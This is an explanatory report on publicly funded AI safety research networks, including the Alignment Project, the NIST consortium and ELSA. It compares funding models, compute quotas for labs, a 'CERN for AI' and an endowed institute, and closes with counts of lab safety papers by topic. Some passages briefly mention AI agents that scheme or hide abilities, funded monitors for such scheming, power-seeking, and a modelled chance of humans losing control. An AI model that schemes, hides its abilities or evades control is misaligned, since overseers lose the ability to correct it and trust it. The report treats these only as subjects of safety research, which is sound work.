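# Publicly funded research networks for AI safety that join government, universities and companies

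## What these networks are and how they differ

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to act as people intend. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia backed the fund together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

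A cross-sector research network is a standing arrangement in which public, academic, corporate or charitable bodies do or fund research together under shared rules. The Alignment Project is one example, and the European Union and the United States run others. The sectors have reason to work together. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they own the models that researchers most need to study. Universities employ many people who have no stake in selling those models. Governments can fund work that benefits everyone but that companies could not easily charge for.

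A cross-sector network has organizations from several sectors working under common rules across many projects. A government laboratory, by contrast, employs its own scientists and answers to one owner. An ordinary research grant connects one funder to one team for one project. In an industry-only club, such as the Frontier Model Forum that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, the companies set the rules and provide the funding. The categories can overlap: AISI taken alone is a government laboratory, but this report includes it because much of its work is done through agreements with companies, universities and other governments.

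### Four forms

The forms in use differ most in where the money goes.

| Form | Who pays | Who does the research | Who decides | What a company gets by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a consortium (EU Network of Excellence) | The EU | The universities, institutes and companies in the consortium | The European Commission picks the proposal; the consortium runs the programme | A share of the grant and rights to use partners' results |
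| Membership contract with a public laboratory (NIST consortium) | Each member covers its own costs; NIST pays its own staff | NIST staff and members, in task groups | NIST | A hand in early drafts of standards and test methods |
| Pooled fund (Alignment Project) | Governments, companies and charities | Grant holders | AISI and the other funders, with an expert advisory board | Research it can use, for part of the cost |
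| National institute with outside partners (AISI) | The national government | The institute's staff, sometimes jointly with partners | The institute and its ministers | Expert testing of its models, and joint studies |

The EU designed the Network of Excellence to bring separate research groups into a lasting joint programme. It funds these networks through its multi-year research fund, the framework programme, which is called Horizon Europe for 2021 to 2027. ELSA, described in Lancaster University's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, is one such network that works on safety. CISPA, a German centre for information security in Saarbrücken, coordinates its 26 research institutions and companies. The members divide the work into research programmes on technical robustness, privacy and human oversight, each led by a member. Lancaster leads the oversight programme with teams from the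 Alan Turing Institute, Birmingham, CISPA and the Italian consortium CINI. Companies in these networks are research partners with their own tasks. EU auditors have looked into whether partners keep working together after the grant ends.

The American network gives its members no grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) with each member. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but not money for the partner, so members fund their own participation. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked members for technical expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure and space for visiting researchers, and said it would select participants on a first-come, first-served basis.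 More than 280 organisations joined. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, they include state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, also joined.

Foreign organisations can join NIST's AI Consortium, but individuals cannot, and NIST screens every applicant. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name in its contract everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly. The contract also restricts what members may say publicly about the consortium. In return, companies get an early role in making standards. One task group writes what NIST calls "zero drafts", preliminary standards that are as complete as the group can make them and then enter the standards process led by the private sector.

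In a pooled fund, several backers pay for research that others carry out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists sixteen backers of the Alignment Project, from UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, to venture investors. Grants in the first round ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Grant holders can also receive credits for cloud computing and commercial models, advice from an AISI researcher, and investment from private funders if their work has commercial promise. Frontier labs that contribute are helping to fund research on a problem they have to solve anyway, so people argue over whether they would have paid for the work without the fund. It is unclear how permanent the arrangement is. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

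National institutes do most of their research in-house. Britain's AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The early institutes could not compel companies to cooperate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Companies take part because they see some use in it. The think tank CSIS compares the possible benefit to that of American crash tests, whose star ratings carmakers put in their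 advertisements (*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). There is also some anecdotal evidence that companies choose between institutes. Several labs told researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work (*The global AI safety institute network, explained*).

These forms overlap. AISI leads the Alignment Project and also tests models itself. NIST houses both the consortium and the American national institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

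### What "AI safety research" covers

The declaration that governments signed at the British AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 tied the term "AI safety" to the most advanced systems. CSIS follows it and treats AI safety as the scientific field that evaluates, prevents and mitigates risks from AI at or beyond the current state of the art. It divides the field into technical and process-based safety. Technical safety covers understanding why a model behaves as it does (assurance), keeping it reliable under hostile or unusual conditions (robustness), and designing it to produce the results its makers wanted (specification, which is close to what others call alignment). Process-based safety covers what the people around the model do, such as how a company tests, documents and monitors what it releases.

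Three studies illustrate the range. In the first, AISI measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models at cyber tasks. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap matters because a company can put safeguards on a closed model and withdraw it, but can do neither with a comparable model that is free to download.

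In the second study, which AISI published in the journal *Science*, researchers ran large-scale experiments to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive to people.

The third line of work comes from ELSA and deals with a system's internal workings. Researchers at Lancaster University develop "prototype-based" machine learning, in which a model classifies a new case by how closely it resembles stored typical examples. A doctor or engineer can inspect these examples, which ordinary deep learning does not provide, and judge whether the resemblance is a good reason for the answer.

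What counts as "AI safety" depends on the funder. ELSA's concerns reach well beyond frontier models to include medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and biometric identification. One of the NIST consortium's task groups works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models, so that analysts can use these models with confidence. Because the networks may fund quite different work under the same label, spending totals across countries are somewhat unreliable. The problem of making frontier models safe is far from solved. At the end of November 2026, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,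 calls for global action* (2026).

### Additionality and capture

Two terms from the study of public spending come up constantly in arguments about these networks.

Additionality is the part of a programme's output that would not have existed without the public money. If a network reports forty papers and its members would have written thirty of them anyway, the additionality is ten papers, and the cost per additional paper is the budget divided by ten. Nobody can observe how many papers the members would have written without the network. Araujo and colleagues had this problem with the Chinese AI Safety Network, a grouping of Chinese organisations with little visible government involvement. They could not tell whether the institutions would have done the projects listed on its website without the network. The same doubt applies to better documented programmes, even those with long lists of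 publications. Additionality can also be a change in the work, for example when a lab publishes a method it would otherwise have kept to itself.

Capture is the steering of a public body or programme, with or without bribery, towards the interests of those it funds, oversees or admits as members. An institute that sees unreleased models only because companies allow it has a reason to soften its published findings about them, and a committee whose best-informed members all work for large firms will tend to define problems as those firms do. Critics had raised this concern about the first institutes by 2024. Summarising the criticism, Araujo and colleagues call the relationship with industry productively close but add that the closeness might affect impartiality. CSIS instead stresses that public institutes lack the financial self-interest that makes a company's own safety work suspect. An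 institute can lack that self-interest and still depend on companies that have it.

### From the first institutes to late 2026

The national institutes began in Britain. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced an institute the same month, and NIST published the call for consortium members on 2 November. Japan followed in February 2024. The European Union gave the role to its new AI Office, which is an odd fit because the Office also enforces the EU's AI Act and so regulates the companies whose models it studies. Singapore designated an existing research centre, and Canada and South Korea announced institutes of their own.

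Governments agreed to link these bodies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the resulting international network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

Starting budgets varied widely. In the comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, Britain had the largest, with over £100 million and a commitment to maintain yearly funding until 2030. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, the EU drew €46.5 million from existing budgets, and Singapore's centre had received a S$50 million grant in 2022. The American institute got $10 million for 2024/25, and Congress had to renew its funding every year. The analysts could not establish a figure for Japan or France.

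Governments then changed the names of these bodies and, in the American case, their purpose. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI. By March 2026 the focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The consortium's 2023 notice had cited that October's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, citing instead a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan, and directed it to work on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American-made AI. NIST chose some of its focus areas according to what it calls "current domestic priorities". Existing members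 did not have to reapply, but each had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Six task groups replaced the nine broad aims of 2023, including one on chemical and biological security that continued from the earlier consortium. NIST expected work to resume fully in August 2026.

CAISI's budget has stayed small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress has also been slow to authorise the institute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 urging Congress to do so by the end of that year. Twenty months later, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to authorise it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*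 (2026).

Britain has continued to spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than ten times CAISI's annual budget, though the sum may be spread over several years. The same package combines public and company support in a new way. It includes an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, backed by £100 million of public money and by model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic with a face value of up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution.

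## Four views on how to spend public money on AI safety research

People who agree that AI safety needs more research disagree about what a government should do. Some want it to fund cross-sector research networks. Others want it to make frontier labs do the research at their own expense. Others want it to build one large laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and a smaller group wants an institute that companies cannot steer. Some people hold more than one of these views. Ian Hogarth, for example, chaired AISI, which works through networks, and Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, lists him among the supporters of an international research laboratory.

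### Fund networks, because safety knowledge is a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good because each catch leaves fewer for the next boat, and satellite networks are not because the operator can cut off anyone who does not pay. Published safety knowledge is a public good because once a team has shown how to detect that a model is hiding an ability, every lab can use the method.

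Blomquist and colleagues, who work at universities and policy institutes, think markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. A company also has a reason to wait for its rivals to pay for safety work, since it will benefit from that work too.

Suppose a method for testing models costs £10 million to develop. It is worth £4 million to each of five labs, because they would have fewer failures to repair, and £30 million to the public, for a total of £50 million. No lab will develop the method alone, because it would spend £10 million to gain £4 million. If a government pays for the method and publishes it, society gains £40 million after the cost.

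The government could get the method for less by offering a subsidy of slightly over £6 million, which would make it worthwhile for a single lab to pay the rest. But that lab might keep the method to itself, and then the other four labs would lose £16 million of benefit and the public would lose most of its £30 million. Networks can address this with shared rules that oblige members to publish their results or license them to one another.

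Governments can wait for others to pay, just as labs can. If British residents received a tenth of the public benefit, they would gain £3 million from a method that cost Britain £10 million. This gives countries a reason to share the cost, as Britain, Canada and Australia do in the Alignment Project. Sometimes one party gains enough to fund the work alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may form such a group on AI safety. A lab could also be in this position. If one lab stood to gain £12 million from the method, it would develop it without help, and a public grant would have no additionality.

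One objection to the whole argument is that labs could pool their own money. In the example, the five labs gain £20 million between them, so if each put in £2 million, each would end up £2 million better off. Three labs would be enough, at £3.3 million each, but the other two would then get the method for free, and every lab would rather be one of those two.

In October 2023 the four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up a joint fund for independent research. The fund totals more than $10 million and has paid for two rounds of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In the second round, 11 teams shared over $5 million after more than 100 proposals were submitted, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, received a grant to build monitors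 for scheming by AI agents. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to help judge whether models could enable dangerous work with viruses, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Rival labs can use all of this work, so pooling money clearly can produce public goods.

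The amounts are very small, however. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). At that rate, $10 million lasts about four hours. The first round of the Alignment Project, which has governments among its backers, was roughly three times the size of the entire AI Safety Fund. The fund has also been slow. The call for proposals went out in late 2024, and the Forum announced the winners in December 2025. In the meantime, the Meridian Institute, which administered the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

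The small sums are consistent with each lab waiting for the others to pay. But labs may instead prefer to do safety research in-house, where they can direct it and keep the results. In that case, the size of the fund is a poor measure of how much they spend on it.

Blomquist and colleagues write that some safety work also makes models more capable, and some requires very capable models in the first place. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Publishing such work has a downside that the invented example leaves out, and a network may have to restrict who sees the results. They add that calling safety a shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the few developers and states with the most control over it.

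### Make the labs do it, because they have the models, chips and staff

People who put the labs' accountability first would spend little public money on safety research. The labs create the risk, and they already own the models and chips and employ many of the experts. A government could require them to devote a fixed share of their resources to safety, and their customers and investors would bear the cost.

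Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reviews several proposals of this kind. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a fuller set of rules: minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the model a lab can use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants labs to slow down and use the time they gain for safety research.

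Compute is attractive to regulate because governments can detect and count it, which makes a quota easier to check than a promise to be careful. They could monitor chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety promises. Wallsten (2026) notes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. The company cited competitive pressure. In a 2025 assessment of seven leading companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the best overall grade was C+ and no company scored above D for its planning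 on existential safety. Supporters of quotas can cite this record as a reason to bind every lab at once, so that no lab falls behind its competitors by complying.

### Whose chips should safety research take?

A lab that gives more chips to safety has to take them from something else. Gan's model compares taking them from serving customers with taking them from capability research, which makes models more powerful. The lab in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 45 percent serving customers and 5 percent in safety. Gan assumes the 5 percent and does not recommend it as a target. The nearest real figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The staff who produced that estimate relied on best-effort labels.

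The model covers a period of very rapid progress, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six months. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent probability that humans lose control of AI during this period. That figure is an input based on judgment, and the model's results are only as good as such judgments.

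The danger in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much the lab has learned about safety. Written out, it is

danger = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk accumulates for as long as a model of a given ability is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in ability, no matter how slowly the lab makes it. Each increase of about 0.7 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the danger from then on. Half of the lab's initial rate of learning comes from studying models it has already deployed, which needs no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

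If the chips come from serving customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If they come from capability research, progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to build up before the most dangerous abilities arrive. However, the lab also spends more months exposed to state risk at each level, and customers wait longer for the finished system. The delay is fairly modest, at about four months if the research share is halved, because research slows by less than the cut in its compute and the lab's total compute keeps growing.

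Gan then considers a regulator that reduces the risk as far as possible while customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers fund the extra safety work at a constant rate, the safety share rises to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety work early lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of service. Customers lose less early on because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models, and knowledge gained then reduces the risk from that point on. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

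Whether it costs less to take chips for safety research from customers or from capability research depends mainly on how much customers can use the chips that become free when capability research stops at the end of the period. If customers can use those chips at once, each month of delay in reaching that point costs them a great deal, so it is better to take the safety chips from customers now. If the freed chips would mostly sit idle, delay costs little and capability research should give up the chips instead. In the baseline, customers should give them up if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute once the period ends.

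Other assumptions can settle the matter whatever customers are able to use later:

| Assumption | Baseline | Capability research should pay | Customers should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in capability research | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| How strongly research speed responds to compute (1 = in proportion) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| How the value of service grows with its quantity (1 = in proportion) | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |

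Once the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking another chip from them does more harm than taking it from capability research. Varying the length of the period between 9 and 36 months makes little difference. The starting probability of catastrophe makes none, so someone who finds 75 percent absurd can still use the comparison.

The share of compute spending that goes to research has been both above and below 64 percent. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic put at least 62 percent into uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the latest figure that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's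 research share could still be below 64 percent.

The model describes a single lab with no aims of its own, and a regulator who can see what every chip is doing. Real regulators would struggle to see this much. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute as one pool and does not assess it workload by workload. Someone would also have to decide whether a given experiment counts as safety or capability research. A fixed rule does worst when safety work also speeds up capabilities. Because it is set in advance, it can then leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a rule made with full knowledge. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the same fixed rule leaves that probability above 99 percent. Governments have so far stopped well short of quotas. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised monitoring,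 independent audits and oversight by their boards, but no compute for safety research.

Gan does not compare quotas with public grants, but one variant of the model is relevant to that choice. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips, extra safety compute helps little and slowing down helps more. The case for a quota therefore depends on whether chips are what safety research lacks. Even a generous quota would leave the lab free to choose the topics and keep the results private, unless the rule also required openness, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

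### Build one institution, a "CERN for AI"

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could match the scientific superpowers alone. Supporters of a CERN for AI think Europe is in a similar position today and wastes money by dividing it among many partners.

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, published in 2024 by the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, makes the boldest version of this case. It describes the EU's public investment in general-purpose AI as "far too scattered" and blames political compromises. In one programme, sixteen member states set out to train models in their own languages with less than €100 million between them. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. Spreading chips across many countries also makes them much less efficient for large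 training runs, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

The proposed remedy is 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on no more than five campuses, with researchers gathered in a single main hub. The estimated cost is €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for connections between chips, and €4.5 billion for a staff of 3,000.

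Juijn and colleagues' argument about safety depends less on size. They think that private labs mostly copy one another's strategies, and that the easy path the labs all follow is unlikely to lead to trustworthy AI. A public institute could run three to ten programmes at once on approaches the labs neglect, and accept that some will fail. Their examples of neglected approaches include systems that provably stay within set limits, and mechanistic interpretability, which uncovers the patterns inside a model that shape its behaviour.

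This second argument has held up better than the first. The planned budget of €10.5 billion a year was meant to match the leading companies by 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of over $22 billion. A European institute with the planned budget could no longer keep up with the largest labs, but it could still pursue ideas they ignore.

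*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a single institution that would also fund a network of outside researchers. Its programme directors would award grants to universities and companies across Europe, much as DARPA, the US defence research agency, does. In-house teams would handle work that is too sensitive to share, such as research on cyberattacks, or that people need to work on together for years. The institution would choose only programmes that universities and companies are unlikely to take on themselves, in effect a test of additionality. It would also reserve at least 25 percent of compute and staff spending for foundational research, because the Centre expects money to drift towards quick commercial wins otherwise. The main differences from an EU Network of Excellence are the shared chips and a single director's power to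 decide who works on what.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a closer copy of CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they credit CERN's success to six features, including a treaty that secures funding for decades, a single site, and a governing body with a political and a scientific delegate from each country. CERN also takes only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests.

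The Centre's blueprint differs from this model on two points. It would accept money from companies and give some of them partial rights to the results, while member countries kept ultimate control. It would also avoid a treaty, which takes years to negotiate. The Centre prefers a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for partnerships between public and private bodies. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's supercomputers, took that form and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. A body founded by treaty would take longer to start, but later governments would find it harder to cut its funding.

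The European Commission describes some of its plans as similar to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison because the "AI gigafactories" are supercomputers in different places, and the programme on AI for science consists largely of ordinary Horizon Europe funding calls. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful about RAISE, the Commission's planned body for AI in science, and thinks that with the right design it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI.

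The name covers projects that have little in common. Wallsten cites a catalogue by the Simon Institute, a think tank, that lists fourteen proposals, from shared computing infrastructure to international centres for safety testing. Belfield goes further than most in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) and suggests that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models in one joint project. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous concentrations of chips and says the plan would be much less compelling otherwise. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, thinks that different designs could lead to such different outcomes that the term may not be worth keeping (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

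Chatham House sees advantages in a treaty body, which would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. It also lists obstacles. An institute devoted to safety would probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on the labs for information, as networks do. Its staff would be further from the people who build those models, and the best safety research may require working closely with them. Labs might also refuse to let copies of their models leave the building. These objections are weaker for work that does not need the newest models, such as some interpretability research, which is also the easiest kind to do in a network.

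### Keep companies out, with a freestanding endowed body

Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, worries most about dependence on a government, a university or a company, and argues that each fails in a different way as a home for the research.

Government bodies are vulnerable to politics. The American institute lasted only about eighteen months in its original form, and the Commerce Secretary dismissed its earlier mission as "censorship". Wallsten says something similar happened to the British institute when it changed its name, but the comparison is weak because the British body is still testing frontier models and is getting more money.

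Universities have their own politics, which can affect the research groups they house. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was among the most influential research groups on AI governance and won a grant of up to £13.3 million in 2018. Its host faculty froze its fundraising in 2020, declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and closed it in April 2024. Wallsten blames a poor fit between an interdisciplinary centre with outside money and the structures of a university department, though some accounts also point to controversies around its director.

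Bodies that rely on industry money tend towards consensus. Wallsten's example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely pay for. It has produced useful things, including a public database of AI incidents, but little that would make its funders uncomfortable. Relying on one charity is also risky, as with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which gets most of its money from a single philanthropic source.

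Wallsten proposes a small freestanding institute with an endowment of $250 million. The endowment would provide about $12 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's annual budget, and support fourteen resident scholars. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to take their money back. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the institute would publish its conflict-of-interest rules. It would be located well away from Washington and Brussels so that its staff would not spend their time networking with officials.

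Two precedents support the design. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, so Meta cannot cut off the money. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico has been an independent centre for research on complex systems for four decades, and companies pay for access to its ideas without directing its research. But a secure endowment does not by itself lead people to study the most important questions. Wallsten notes that the Oversight Board spends its time on individual content decisions because these are concrete and achievable.

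The labs would be among the main donors. Wallsten thinks they would benefit from credible independent analysis, since a preventable disaster could bring excessive regulation on all of them. They would lose control of the money once it was in the trust. Wallsten wants two or three labs and one or two foundations to pay for a small start, and would then raise the endowment over the first two years, using early research to impress donors. The plan is weakest during those two years, when the institute would be asking the companies it assesses for money. Wallsten accepts that founders shape an institution more than anyone who comes later, and therefore thinks the rules must limit their influence first.

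The institute would study governance and do no technical safety research. Its scholars would examine whether the labs' safety policies change what the labs do, model how companies and countries compete, and analyse accidents. Wallsten thinks they would not need access to models or chips. The model is the RAND Corporation, the American think tank whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without handling nuclear material. The institute would avoid the dependence on labs that troubles every technical programme. But it could not replace a technical programme, because $12 million a year would pay for very little compute.

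Wallsten also acknowledges that RAND's researchers had great influence without democratic oversight and that their assumptions contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam. Protecting an institute from donors and ministers can leave nobody able to correct it if it goes wrong. As safeguards, Wallsten proposes outside reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival, and a readiness to redesign or abandon it if its work has not informed any decision after five years.

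The plan needs no public money. A government persuaded by it could leave the labs and foundations to pay, or make a single large payment into such a trust and give up control, which ministers rarely like to do. Hoos and Irgens offer a way to exclude company money from technical research as well, through public funding under a treaty, but it would cost far more.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

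1. **Would the frontier labs do this research anyway?** If they would, grants to networks and quotas on labs both add little. The answer probably varies by subject, and a count of the labs' published papers by topic can show part of it.
2. **Can outsiders do useful work without the labs' chips and models?** The Alignment Project's grants are tiny beside a frontier lab's spending on chips. If safety research needs far more compute than such grants can buy, the case for quotas or for a shared laboratory becomes much stronger.
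3. **Who owns the results, and who may publish them?** The public-good argument works only when other labs can actually use what a network produces. Contracts decide this, and they differ a great deal between the EU, the United States and Britain.
4. **Who chooses what gets studied?** Juijn and colleagues think companies crowd into the same few approaches. A network whose company members set the agenda could reproduce the same pattern with public money.
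5. **How much influence do members gain, and what limits it?** Wallsten expects dependence on companies to weaken research even when everyone means well. Evidence from other industries, and from the rules that existing networks apply, can test this.
6. **Do networks hold together and move fast enough?** Supporters of a single institution expect partners to drift apart when the grant ends, and to take too long to start in the first place.

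## Would the frontier labs do this research anyway?

The frontier labs already do some safety research at their own expense. They publish papers, test their models before release and investigate their own accidents. But they work much harder on some topics than on others, and their choice of topics has changed quickly. A funder therefore has to judge topic by topic whether the labs would do the research anyway, and reassess every year or so.

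### How to measure what the money adds

The easiest way to estimate how much a grant adds to what the labs would do anyway is to count what they publish and check whether the grant covers something they leave out. But labs keep some research private, especially work that would help rivals or attackers, so a topic can look neglected when labs are already studying it.

Funders can partly correct for this by thinking about what the labs have reason to do. A company will probably work on a technique that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use, whether or not any papers appear, but it probably won't spend ten years on research that leads to nothing anyone can sell. Funders can also use this reasoning to predict future work, which they can't do by counting old papers, but two sensible people can easily reach different answers.

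Rejected applicants would provide the best evidence, because they show what happens to similar projects without a grant. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60, so 41 shortlisted teams got no grant. Suppose that 48 of the 60 funded teams finish their projects, and that 30 percent of the rejected teams finish theirs with other money. At that rate, about 18 of the funded projects would have been finished without the fund, so the fund produces about 30 additional projects. Its £27 million then works out at about £900,000 per additional project, twice the average grant of £450,000.

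The comparison is not quite fair, because reviewers try to pick the better teams, and better teams can raise money elsewhere more easily. Evaluators usually deal with this by comparing only the applicants just above and just below the cut-off, but that would leave very few teams here. Even with all 101 teams, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It is also too early to compare them, because projects usually last one year, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, and the first should have started around the beginning of 2026.

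A funder can also ask applicants whether the research would happen anyway. For its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme with grants of up to £200,000, AISI seeks proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AISI's *Grants*). Applicants have a strong incentive to promise this. The Alignment Project does not ask for such a promise. Its reviewers score relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal can earn credit for filling a gap in existing knowledge, but a lab may be about to fill the same gap.

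### What the labs published from 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) combined a count of papers with an analysis of incentives. They counted research on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, including papers from the server only if the first author worked at one of the labs. They found 80 papers and put each in a single category.

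They then judged how much reason a company has to work on each category, based on whether the research would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. From this they made some tentative forecasts.

| Topic | Lab papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 (39%) | Stays well covered |
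| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what goes on inside a model | 19 (24%) | Stays well covered |
| Robustness: good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Stays well covered |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities | 9 (11%) | Stays well covered |
| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they know | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
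| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 (3%) | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms: models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them | 1 (1%) | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems deal with each other | 0 | Stays neglected |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Grows somewhat |

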